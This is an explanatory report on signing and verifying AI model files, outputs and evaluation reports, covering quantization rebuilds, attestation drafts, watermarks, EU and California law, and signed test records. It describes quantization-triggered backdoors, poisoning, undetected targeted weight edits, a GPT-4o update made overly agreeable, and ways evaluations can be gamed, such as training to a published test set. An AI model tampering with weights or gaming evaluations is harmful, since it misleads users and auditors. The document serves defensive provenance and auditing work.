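Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the matrix for the smallest model from the same sample text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to supply the matrix itself, not just the sample text.

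### What the quantizer should sign

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything that went into the file. For the volunteer's copy, it would look like this:

| Input | What the volunteer would record |
|---|---|
| $W$ | Digest of the hospital's full-precision weights |
| $\theta$ | Number format for each tensor |
| $C$ | Digest of the calibration matrix |
| $E$ | llama.cpp release, contraction off, processor type |
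| $M$ | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata |

Independent rebuilders would follow the manifest, compare digests and publish signed results in a transparency log. The downloader would only have to read the log. If the output is the same on every rebuilder's machine, one honest rebuilder is enough to reveal that the volunteer altered the file. Developers usually publish weights in another format, so someone often has to convert them to full-precision GGUF first. Liu and Tsai tested this conversion on one repository and reproduced the published file exactly.

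An exact rebuild will reveal even a single-bit change the volunteer made while quantizing, but it won't reveal a problem with the inputs. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack in which the source weights behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized to a GGUF format. An honest volunteer would then publish a harmful file, and every rebuild would match it. Liu and Tsai ran the published attack code on a small model without success, but only in a preliminary attempt. A dishonest volunteer could also choose a calibration matrix that makes the model worse in a particular way. The manifest would show which matrix he used, but not whether it was a reasonable choice.

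The check is much weaker if honest rebuilds can differ, because the rebuilder has to judge whether a mismatch is rounding noise. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering could pass as noise. Moving a 4-bit code up or down by one typically changes a weight about 20 times as much as rounding does, so a statistical test can detect such edits if there are enough of them. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a rebuilder who didn't know the original environment could miss about two million random edits.

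Targeted edits are even harder to detect. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the numbers that represent one word in the model's vocabulary, after which the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the change. The editing method isn't fully reliable, since a similar edit failed to change the model's answer to "two plus two equals", but the missed change is a good reason to insist on exact rebuilds.

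A rebuilder might hope to save work by checking a random sample of blocks. If someone has altered $m$ of the $N$ blocks in a file, checking

$$k = \frac{N}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

of them is enough to keep the chance of missing the tampering below $\delta$. For a 95% chance of detection, this is 3% of the file if the attacker altered 100 blocks and 30% if he altered 10. The rebuilder would still have to download all 800 GB of source weights to confirm that they are the ones named in the manifest, because nobody can check part of a file against a digest of the whole.

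Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by quantizing their own models. IBM's *gguf* repository contains an automated pipeline that converts, tests and publishes GGUF versions of the Granite models, so people who already trust IBM's weights don't have to trust a stranger's copy. Aldermoor could do the same and sign the smaller files along with the originals. That wouldn't help users of the hospital's version unless the hospital also published its own 4-bit copy.

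### A draft standard for the whole chain

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a set of linked statements that runs from the training data to each answer. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its author renews it. It is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted. The latest version, 01, is dated 26 August 2026. Version 00, from 31 March, has these records:

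| Record | Main contents | Link to the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Merkle root of all the documents, number of documents, claims about licences and screening | None |
| Model weights | Digest of the weights, parameter count, name of the training run | Digest of the training-data record |
| Quantization | Digests before and after, error in each layer, digest of the quantizing program | Digest of the weights record |
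| Deployment | Digest of the weights on the server, public key for signing answers, hardware attestation | Digest of the weights or quantization record |
| Answer | Digests of the prompt, the answer and the weights | Name of the deployment |

An auditor starts with an answer and follows the links back to the training data, checking each signature. The provider's root key authorises the keys that sign its models and answers. Sharif notes that an attacker who obtained the root key could forge the entire chain. The provider has that key, so it could do the same.

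Version 00 wouldn't fully cover the hospital's model. It has no record for fine-tuning. Its weights record has a field for training data but none for a parent model, so the hospital would have nowhere to name Aldermoor's checkpoint. The quantization record leaves out the calibration matrix. It includes a digest of the quantizing program, which shows whether two people used the same program but not how to build an equivalent one for another processor.

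Sharif relies on error limits where Liu and Tsai would require an exact rebuild. The record gives the largest and the mean squared error for each layer, and the verifier is supposed to reject a file that exceeds the limits. This would catch crude tampering but would probably miss an edit like the one that changed the opposite of "hot", because each change was so small. Liu and Tsai recommend that the draft also require the calibration matrix and the environment. They point out that SLSA's provenance format already has general fields that could hold both, so making those fields compulsory for quantized models might be enough.

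The draft also specifies that every signature use P-256, the curve Chrome will soon reject in certificate authorities' keys. Sharif leaves post-quantum signatures to a future revision.

### Signing the training data

To sign a dataset under this draft, Aldermoor would hash every document, arrange the digests in a Merkle tree and sign the root. In Sharif's example of 15 million documents, proving that one is on the list takes 24 digests, or 768 bytes, and doesn't reveal the others. A newspaper could use such a proof to show that Aldermoor had listed one of its articles. But the digest matches only an exact copy, so the same article with different spacing would count as a different document. The tree also doesn't provide a comparably short proof that an article is missing from the list.

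The dataset record also has fields for licences and for screening against poisoned documents, which are planted to corrupt the model. In the example, Aldermoor uses these fields to claim that every document is licensed and that screening flagged none. The signature shows only that Aldermoor made these claims. Research in 2026 also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model, making it act against its developer's intentions, so a signed origin is not evidence that the data is harmless.

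It is much harder to show that Aldermoor trained the model on the listed documents and nothing else. The only link between the training data's digest and the checkpoint's digest is that Aldermoor put both in the same signed statement. If it also trained on a library of pirated books and left them off the list, every signature would still be valid. Even a small omission could matter. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size. In his example, that many would be one in 60,000 of the documents. Spoczynski and Melara say existing tools lack an efficient way to bind statements about training data to the resulting model.

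### Zero-knowledge proofs about training data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it followed every step of training on a dataset that it keeps private. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, consider this too expensive for large language models and propose a cheaper proof that skips the training steps. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on data from a hospital:

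1. The hospital arranges its records in a tree and signs the root together with a description of the dataset.
2. The company fine-tunes a base model with weights $W_0$ and gets new weights $W$. It publishes commitments to the hospital's signature, to the description and to the change in the weights, $\Delta W = W - W_0$. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it.
3. For each layer $j$, the company generates a list of random-looking numbers $v_j$ from the secret values it used in the commitments to the signature and description. It multiplies each weight change by the corresponding number and adds up the results to get $B_j = \langle \Delta W_j, v_j \rangle$.
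4. With each answer, the company proves that the hospital's signature is genuine, that it calculated $\Delta W$ and every $B_j$ correctly, and that the proof belongs to this prompt and this answer.

Namazi and colleagues claim "statistical guarantees" that the model couldn't have reached its final state without exposure to the hospital's data. The steps don't support this claim, because none of the checks depends on how the company obtained $W$. The company could get the hospital's signature, train only on other data, calculate $\Delta W$ and $B_j$ from the resulting weights, and pass every check. The formal security proof doesn't rule this out either, since it defines a forgery as a proof based on a description the hospital never signed.

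The company has proved that it holds a signed description of a dataset and a set of weights. It hasn't proved that it used the dataset to produce the weights, or that it used no other data. It also hasn't proved that those weights produced the answer, which would take a separate zero-knowledge proof of inference.

The experiments were also small. Namazi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 medical questions and ran their tests on a laptop. They report that generating a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds, but they give a time of 122 seconds when comparing their system with others and don't explain the difference. Their times for one, two and three datasets also match those for 8, 16 and 32 layers to a hundredth of a millisecond. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so one set may be a copying error. They tried at most three datasets and say that rising overhead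 limits the method beyond that. A general-purpose model like Aldermoor's could easily draw on thousands of datasets.

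## Signing what a model outputs

A customer of Aldermoor's API receives text, not a file he could trace back through such a chain, so Aldermoor has to sign each answer. Suppose he runs a website that compares home insurance and uses the model to check whether a certain policy covers flood damage. The model answers "No." If Aldermoor signed only those three characters, the signature would be genuine but nearly useless, because anyone could present the signed text as the answer to a different question.

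### An envelope for one answer

Aldermoor should instead sign a short record of the whole exchange:

```
answer record
  model           digest of the signed manifest, or a commitment to secret weights
  system prompt   salted digest
  prompt          salted digest of the conversation so far
  output          salted digest of the answer
  settings        temperature 0.7, length limit 1,000 words
  previous        digest of the preceding record, if there is one
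  nonce           random number supplied by the customer
  time            2026-12-05 10:14:07 UTC
```

The record takes a few hundred bytes and fits in a CMS or DSSE envelope under its own content type. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. The temperature is one of the sampling settings, which control how the service picks each word from the model's candidates. At a high temperature, the service often picks unlikely words.

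| Field left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Output | The signature fits any answer |
| Prompt | Someone moves "No." to a different question |
| System prompt | Someone tells the model to disparage every policy and presents the result as its ordinary judgement |
| Model | Nobody can match the answer to a release or a safety report |
| Settings | Someone raises the temperature until the model rambles and publishes the result as typical |
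| Time | Nobody can tell whether the answer came before a change of model or the theft of a key |
| Nonce | A reseller sends an old answer to a repeated question |

The nonce matters because the customer's program asks some questions every morning, such as whether a policy is still on sale. A reseller could save money by sending Monday's answer again on Friday, and the prompt digest would still match. Checking the time catches a reused answer only if it is older than the delay the customer tolerates (Sharif recommends 300 seconds). The customer therefore puts a nonce, a fresh random number, in each request and rejects any answer whose record lacks it. Sharif's record also has a nonce, but the customer checks only that he hasn't seen it before. This means the customer has to remember old nonces, and he can't tell when the reseller is reusing an answer first obtained for someone else who asked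 the same question.

Version 00 of Sharif's draft has no field for the system prompt or the sampling settings. It has a sequence number, which helps an auditor notice missing records but also lets any customer estimate traffic by sending two requests an hour apart. The customer is supposed to rebuild the signed record from the answer and its HTTP headers, but the listed headers omit the model version and the deployment name. The draft also doesn't specify how to encode the record as bytes, so an extra space would make a genuine signature fail verification. Sending the exact signed bytes, as DSSE does, would solve both problems.

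The model field should hold a digest of the weights, not just a model name, because Aldermoor can assign the same name to new weights overnight. Even with a digest, the customer must trust Aldermoor's claim that those weights produced the answer. Anthropic's planned signing of inference and the FlashProve proof system address this gap.

A signed answer can also mislead even when every field is accurate. Anyone with an account can ask the model to repeat a defamatory sentence and get Aldermoor's signature on it. The prompt digest helps only if readers insist on seeing the prompt and ignore the answer if its owner refuses.

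Customers who might need an answer as evidence should save the public key and its certificate along with the record. Sharif recommends replacing the signing keys at least monthly and removing each old key from the public list 30 days later. After that, a customer who hasn't saved the key would have to ask Aldermoor for it, possibly during a dispute with Aldermoor.

### Keeping the prompt private

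The record contains digests so that the customer can show it to an auditor, or Aldermoor can publish it in a log, without exposing the conversation. However, a plain digest gives a short prompt little protection. If a clinic's program always sends "Summarise the HIV test results of" and a name, an attacker can hash that sentence with each of five million names and look for a match. A graphics card can do this in less than a second, since it computes billions of SHA-256 digests a second.

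A salt prevents the guessing. It is a random string $r$, here 32 bytes long, that the service joins to the prompt $p$ before hashing:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, p).$$

An attacker who guesses the right name still can't confirm it without the salt $r$, which Aldermoor sends to the customer separately from the record. To prove what he asked, the customer hands over $r$ and the prompt $p$. He can't substitute a different prompt because he would have to find a second input with the same digest. Each field needs its own salt so that he can reveal the answer without revealing the prompt.

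For the system prompt, Aldermoor can keep one secret salt per version. The digest then stays the same until the instructions change, so customers can notice a change the day it happens without learning what the instructions are. With a new salt for every answer, the digest would change every time, and customers couldn't tell whether the instructions had changed.

Sharif's version 00 uses an unsalted digest of the prompt. Leaving the digest out of the headers gives limited protection, because someone with the rest of the record can guess prompts, insert the digest of each, and check whether the signature verifies.

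### Streaming and tool calls

Most chat services stream their answers, sending words as the model produces them. HTTP headers normally go out before the text, so they can't contain a signature that covers the complete answer. Sharif puts the signature in a final message after the last word. Until it arrives, the customer is reading unsigned text, and an attacker who cuts the connection can remove a warning from the end of an answer. This is a small risk for a person reading a screen, but a program that makes payments on the model's advice should wait for the final message.

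The draft also allows the service to sign pieces as it goes, using a running hash. If $x_j$ is the $j$-th piece of text,

$$r_j = H(r_{j-1} \,\|\, x_j),$$

so a signature on $r_j$ covers everything up to that point, in order. The last signed piece must also carry a mark that it is the last, or a customer could mistake a truncated answer for a complete one.

A model may call a tool, such as a web search or a database query, and read the result before writing its answer. If the customer's own software runs the tool, the result goes back to Aldermoor as part of the next prompt, and the prompt digest covers it. If Aldermoor runs the tool on its own servers, the answer depends on text that the customer never sent and may never see, so the record should include a salted digest of each tool result. The "previous" field links the steps into a chain, so removing or reordering a step changes the later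 digests. If a web page gives the wrong price, Aldermoor's signature shows only that the model was given that page.

A tool can call another company's model. Sharif's companion draft on messages between models and tools lets the tool's reply carry the second model's signature. The final answer can then include evidence from both providers.

### Signing a billion answers a day

Suppose Aldermoor serves a billion answers a day, an average of 11,600 a second, with peaks of about 35,000. It signs them with ML-DSA-87, the post-quantum scheme it uses for its weights. If one processor core can make 5,000 such signatures a second, seven cores can handle the peak, which is very little compared with the hardware that runs the model. Protecting the key takes more hardware, because secure signing devices are slower than ordinary processors. At an assumed 1,000 signatures a second per device, Aldermoor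 would need 35 devices, each with access to a key whose signatures customers trust.

Batching cuts this to one signature per second. Every second, Aldermoor arranges that second's records in a Merkle tree, as a transparency log does, and signs only the root. Each customer gets the signed root and an inclusion proof. With 35,000 leaves, the proof needs at most 16 digests (512 bytes), since 15 would cover only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves.

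| | Signature on each answer | Signature on each second's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures per day | 1,000,000,000 | 86,400 |
| Signing devices at the peak | 35 | 1 |
| Signatures to store per day | 4.6 TB | 400 MB |
| Proof sent with each answer | 4,627 bytes | 5,139 bytes |

Batching saves signing work and storage, but it increases the amount of data sent to a customer with a single question, as the last row shows. That customer still has to receive the whole root signature, plus the inclusion proof. Together these are more than twice as long as an answer of a few hundred words, which is about 2,000 bytes. Customers who send many requests can download each root signature once and need only 512 bytes for each further answer in the batch. To reissue lost proofs, Aldermoor would also have to keep 32 GB of leaf digests a day.

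The drawback is a delay of up to a second before the proof arrives. Few people would notice this in a streamed answer that took ten seconds to write. The inclusion proofs also contain digests of other customers' records, which is another reason to salt the fields.

Aldermoor can put the 86,400 daily roots in a public log, though it could never log a billion separate answers. Once a root is logged, nobody can add an answer for that second, so Aldermoor can't later produce a more cautious reply and claim to have sent it at the time.

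### When somebody copies the text

Text almost never stays with its signature. The customer pastes the answer into an email without the record. If he keeps the record but trims the first sentence, corrects a comma or paraphrases the answer, the output digest no longer matches. A student who hands in an essay written by Aldermoor's model has good reason to discard the signature and can do so easily.

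A missing signature is therefore not evidence that a human wrote the text, or that another company's model did. Weights are different, because a developer can announce that it signs every release and users can then refuse unsigned weights. Nobody can refuse all unsigned text, since nearly everything people write is unsigned.

A signature lets someone who has the record prove that Aldermoor issued the text. People often expect it to show whether an AI wrote the text too, but even a valid signature is poor evidence of that. If a user asks the model to repeat a poem by Emily Dickinson, Aldermoor will sign the poem as its model's output. A detector of AI text has to work when nobody wants to prove where the text came from, and after the text has been edited, so it risks flagging people's own writing as AI-generated.

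### Content Credentials

Pictures and video are easier because their file formats have room for a signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the specification behind Content Credentials, the most widely used signed envelope for media. The envelope is called a manifest, though it holds more than the lists of digests that signers of weights call by that name. It has these parts:

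1. Assertions are individual statements about the file. One may state that a generative model created it, and another may list the edits. A file made from older files can have an assertion for each of these "ingredients", which points to the ingredient's own manifest.
2. One assertion holds a digest of the file's content. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a digest can't cover itself, so this assertion also lists the range of bytes to skip.
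3. The claim lists every assertion with its digest, along with the software that assembled them.
4. A signature covers the claim. Its format is COSE, an internet standard that does much the same job as CMS in a more compact encoding.
5. A certificate chain identifies the signer, and the viewer's software compares it with a trust list of approved certificate authorities.

A changed assertion no longer matches its digest in the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature. CMS uses the same two-step arrangement for content and signed attributes.

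| Part | CMS | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the content | A signed attribute, covering all of the content | An assertion, covering everything outside the skipped bytes |
| Further statements | Signed attributes with registered numbers | Assertions with text labels |
| Bytes under the signature | The attributes if there are any, otherwise the content | A fixed label, the protected headers and the claim |
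| Earlier versions of the file | No standard field | Ingredient assertions |
| Signer's identity | The same kind of certificate | The same kind of certificate |
| Whom to trust | Left to other standards | A published trust list |
| Independent time | Timestamp token as an unsigned attribute | The same kind of token in an unprotected header |

COSE removes the ambiguity behind Strenzke's attack (third row). Its protected headers always have their own place in the signed bytes, even when they are empty, so an attacker can't delete them and present their bytes as the content. The trust list fills another gap in CMS. Verifiers can use it to confirm the signer's identity, but they must rely on the signer for the picture's accuracy. That is how a Nikon camera was able to sign an image it hadn't taken.

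Several large image services use the format. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to generated images in 2024 and later to Sora videos. Adobe attaches them to Firefly images, and Google attaches them to images from its Gemini app. Support for text is far behind. The C2PA specification describes a way to hide a manifest in plain text as invisible characters, but a program that cleans up the text will delete them.

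Screenshots, format conversions and platform compression can remove the manifest, so it often doesn't reach the viewer. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video wasn't real, in a description they had to open. The test used one video and examined what viewers saw more than whether the file kept its manifest, but it suggests that most people who saw such videos at the time learned nothing from the signature.

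### A signature inside the words

Text loses anything attached to it when it is copied, so researchers have tried putting the mark in the words themselves. To watermark text, the service uses a secret key to influence which of several plausible words it picks. Someone with the right key can later detect the pattern. Designers usually aim for robustness (mild editing doesn't remove the mark) and soundness (the detector doesn't flag ordinary human writing).

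Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, argue that soundness is too weak for attributing text to a company. It covers only people who write without any knowledge of the keys. An attacker who has collected watermarked answers, or has the public detection key, might compose a bomb recipe that carries Aldermoor's mark, and soundness would not rule this out. They therefore require unforgeability as well. Let $\zeta$ be a text that the attacker submits and $y$ any answer he has received, and let $\Phi(\zeta, y) = 1$ mean that $\zeta$ closely resembles part of $y$. Except with negligible probability,

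$$\mathrm{Ver}(vk, \zeta) = 1 \iff \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1 \text{ for some answer } y.$$

This equivalence combines robustness, meaning that a close copy still verifies, with unforgeability, meaning that anything that verifies must be a close copy.

To achieve this, Lin and colleagues build a robust signature, which, unlike an ordinary one, is also valid for messages close to the one signed. It relies mainly on a property-preserving hash, a digest that lets someone judge whether two messages are close without having both in full. They combine the signature with steganography, which hides data in the choice of words. Without the keys, nobody can feasibly distinguish the marked text from the model's normal output.

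"Close" here means that the attacker has only substituted characters. The proved scheme doesn't cover paraphrasing, or insertions and deletions, which shift everything after them. A student could defeat it with some work by rewriting the essay.

A scheme that accepts text close to the original can also accept text whose meaning has changed. If Aldermoor's model writes "the drug is now approved", changing one letter gives "the drug is not approved", and the altered text may still verify as Aldermoor's. Lin and colleagues therefore add recoverability: the detector returns the original passage, so a reader can compare the two and see that the model didn't write "not". They suggest that a teacher could also use this to judge how far a student relied on AI.

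The paper offers definitions and proofs but no trials on a commercial model. Any provider adopting the scheme would have to change how its model picks words. The text must also be long enough, and allow enough freedom in word choice, to hide a signature, so a reply such as "No." is too short. Someone who downloads Aldermoor's weights can also run them without the watermarking step.

### The ellipse signature

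Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a mark that providers don't have to add. Before choosing a word, a model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The last steps are nearly the same in all modern models. The model scales a list of $d$ internal numbers to a fixed length, which places it on the surface of a sphere. It then multiplies and shifts these numbers to get one score for each word, which stretches the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. Leaving aside a correction for the scores' average,

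$$z = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta), \qquad \|\hat{x}\| = 1,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the point on the sphere, $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed parameters of the model, $\odot$ means multiplying item by item, and $z$ is the list of scores. A checker who knows the parameters runs the calculation backwards from the reported log-probabilities and sees whether the result has length 1.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models (Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss). Each output was closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it. It works from a single generation step, without the prompt.

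With known methods, an attacker who lacks the parameters would have to reconstruct the ellipse from the API's outputs to forge the mark. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknowns. For Llama-3.1-405B, where $d$ is 16,384, this means collecting about 134 million complete outputs, each of which may take many requests. The time to fit the ellipse grows as $d^6$. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and $d = 64$. At 256 times that width, the fitting would take about $256^6$, or 280 trillion, times as much computing. The researchers call the mark "forgery-resistant" because they can't rule out an easier method.

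This mark is a poor fit for Aldermoor because Aldermoor publishes its weights, so anyone can calculate the ellipse and forge the mark. Even if the weights were secret, a checker would need the ellipse, and anyone who has the ellipse can forge outputs. Finlayson and colleagues compare their proposed protocol to symmetric-key message authentication, in which both sides share one key. A trusted auditor could use the protocol, but she couldn't use it to convince anyone who doubted her.

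The mark also depends only on the model's last layer. A fine-tuned version that doesn't change this layer would have the same ellipse and pass as the original. The check doesn't use the prompt, so an old set of probabilities would still pass.

| | Signed answer record | Watermark of Lin and colleagues | Ellipse signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker needs | Exact text, record, public key | Text and detection key | Log-probabilities and secret parameters |
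| Works on pasted text | Only if unaltered and the record is at hand | Yes, with limited substitutions | No |
| Checker could forge it | No | No, in the public-key version | Yes |
| Provider's work | Sign each answer or batch | Change how it picks words | Reveal log-probabilities |

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a mark that machines can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Law firms give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026), whichever is higher (DLA Piper).

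The code of practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to justify its own methods to the authorities. By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026).

According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the code expects providers to mark most content, including pictures and videos, with both signed, timestamped metadata and an invisible watermark that may survive when the metadata is lost. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, believes only C2PA meets the criteria for the metadata layer. A timestamped CMS container would also satisfy a literal reading of the requirement, but hardly any image software could handle one.

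Free-form text, such as words in a chat window, needs only one layer because it can't carry metadata. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) notes that logging, or keeping a record of what the provider generated, suits text but doesn't satisfy the code by itself. The one layer therefore has to be a watermark. Aldermoor's signed answer records would be useful to its customers, but a detached signature that readers never receive can hardly make the text detectable, so Aldermoor should assume that it needs a watermark too. A PDF produced by its model would normally need both layers because it can carry metadata.

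According to the code, detecting the watermark in text is unreliable, especially in short passages, so providers may restrict the detection tool to verified experts. For now, each provider's watermark needs its own detector, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of directing people to the right one. Naming the model and its version in the metadata is optional.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires images, video and audio to carry a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and did not cover text, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Signed metadata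 alone would be unlikely to meet that standard, since a screenshot removes it.

The legislature changed the act within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers providers of any size whose systems are publicly accessible in the state. SB 1000 also rewrote the rules on provenance data. A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill, which defined such data by its compatibility with widely adopted specifications. That definition would favour C2PA.

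From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment to state law will prohibit large online platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data or digital signatures from what their users upload, where keeping them is technically feasible. Platforms will also have to tell users when reliable provenance data shows that a model made or substantially altered the content. The amendment does not stop users from removing a manifest themselves, deliberately or by taking a screenshot. In August the Assembly was considering a further bill, AB 2713, to rework the platforms' duties.

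## Signing evaluation reports

Aldermoor could sign its evaluation report as a PDF in a minute with ordinary contract-signing tools. The outside evaluator could then verify that the file is genuine. But she couldn't tell from the signature which weights produced the claimed 970 refusals in 1,000 dangerous requests, which instructions and filters Aldermoor used with the model, or which requests it sent.

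Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a claim like this "unbound". It may be true of the system Aldermoor tested, but nobody can later work out which system that was. To see how often the system behind a model name changes, they sent the same prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names between 11 March and 10 May 2026. Each response included a fingerprint, a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the server configuration behind the answer. Across 69,600 responses, each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. The fingerprints also changed for the four names that contained a date, which marks a version that OpenAI documents as fixed.

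OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, so many of these changes may have been new hardware or software updates that didn't affect the answers, and an outsider can't tell whether they were. A signed record therefore needs a separate field for each thing that affects the model's behaviour, so readers can see what changed.

### The fields of an evaluation record

Suppose the outside evaluator works for Tarnwick, a fictional testing firm, which repeats Aldermoor's test and gets the same result. It runs the weights on its own machines, with the system prompt and filters that Aldermoor uses for its API. Tarnwick could then put this record in a CMS or DSSE envelope and sign it:

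| Field | Tarnwick's entry | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Digest of the manifest of 160 files, "computed by Tarnwick" | Everything |
| System prompt | 600 words of instructions | Commitment only |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters, version 3.2, both on | Versions; commitment to the rules |
| Test set | Dangerous Requests 2.1, 1,000 requests | Name, version and size; commitment to the requests |
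| Test software | Exact revision of the code | Everything |
| Grading | Grading model and its instructions | Model name; commitment to the instructions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, limit 1,000 words | Everything |
| Attempts | One per request | Everything |
| Result | 970 refusals, 30 answers | Everything |
| Transcripts | All 1,000 conversations | Commitment only |
| Evaluator | Tarnwick's certificate | Everything |

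The entry reads "computed by Tarnwick" because Tarnwick had the weights and hashed them itself. If Tarnwick had tested the model through the API, it would have had to copy the digest from Aldermoor, and the entry should then read "stated by Aldermoor".

The safeguards entry determines whom the result applies to. The figure of 970 was measured with the filters on, so it applies to API customers. People who download the weights don't get the filters, so they need a second record from a test with the filters off.

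The number of attempts matters because a determined user will ask again. If the model refuses with probability 0.97 each time, independently, the chance that it refuses the same request ten times in a row is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74.$$

The same model would then have a refusal rate of 97% with one attempt and 74% with ten. The choice of scoring method can matter just as much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that it can create or reverse an apparent difference in safety.

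### Keeping the tests secret

If Tarnwick published the 1,000 requests, Aldermoor could train its next model to refuse exactly those. The 30 transcripts in which the model answered contain help with dangerous tasks, and the system prompt and filter rules would help people get round them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises advice from its Canadian counterpart that evaluators should state their purpose and method clearly but may withhold datasets about weapons or hacking and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

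For these fields, the public record holds commitments. Tarnwick puts salted digests of the 1,000 transcripts in a Merkle tree and publishes the root in the record. If a regulator later asks for transcript 412, Tarnwick hands over the text, its salt and ten digests from the tree. The regulator recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the record, so Tarnwick can't substitute a more favorable transcript.

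The regulator can also use the commitments for spot checks. Suppose Tarnwick wrongly counted 50 harmful answers as refusals, and the regulator picks 60 of the 970 supposed refusals at random after Tarnwick has signed. The chance of finding at least one of the errors is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{50}{970}\right)^{60} \approx 0.96.$$

This method finds grading errors but not invented transcripts, because a commitment shows that nobody has changed the text since Tarnwick signed, not that the model wrote it.

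*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* describes plans to hide a test's expected answers in a similar way. The AI agent's developers would receive only commitments, which the test software could check. According to the paper, this should make it possible to detect contamination, where a system has seen the test material beforehand. However, a commitment can't reveal that someone gave the developers the answers another way.

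### Who signs, and for what

| Who signs | What the signer answers for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor alone | Every entry in the record | Nobody independent ran the test |
| Tarnwick alone | Having run this test on these weights with this result | Whether customers get the tested system |
| Tarnwick, with a countersignature from Aldermoor | Tarnwick for the test, Aldermoor for saying that it deploys the tested system | Whether Aldermoor's statement is true and stays true |

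When Aldermoor signs alone, it has also chosen, run and graded the test. Tarnwick has less to gain from a good result, though it may want to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information. It calls for rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

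Even a fully independent Tarnwick can't vouch for what runs on Aldermoor's servers, so a countersignature from Aldermoor is useful. Readers couldn't tell what Aldermoor meant by a bare CMS countersignature, so Aldermoor should instead sign a short statement containing the digest of Tarnwick's record, the digest of the weights it is serving, the name of the service and the date. If an investigator later finds different weights on the servers, Aldermoor will have signed a specific false statement, and proving that is much easier than proving that a report was misleading.

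Brundage and colleagues want "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when one of them changes. Aldermoor's statement could lapse whenever Aldermoor changes the weights, system prompt or filters. Aldermoor would then have to sign a new statement, and customers could see that the new digests no longer matched Tarnwick's record. This would have helped in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

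### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In another case from the same month, only a name connected a published score to the model that was released. LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked only 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

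Meta had partly disclosed the difference, since the leaderboard entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. According to AI News, Meta replied that this was "a chat optimized version we experimented with".

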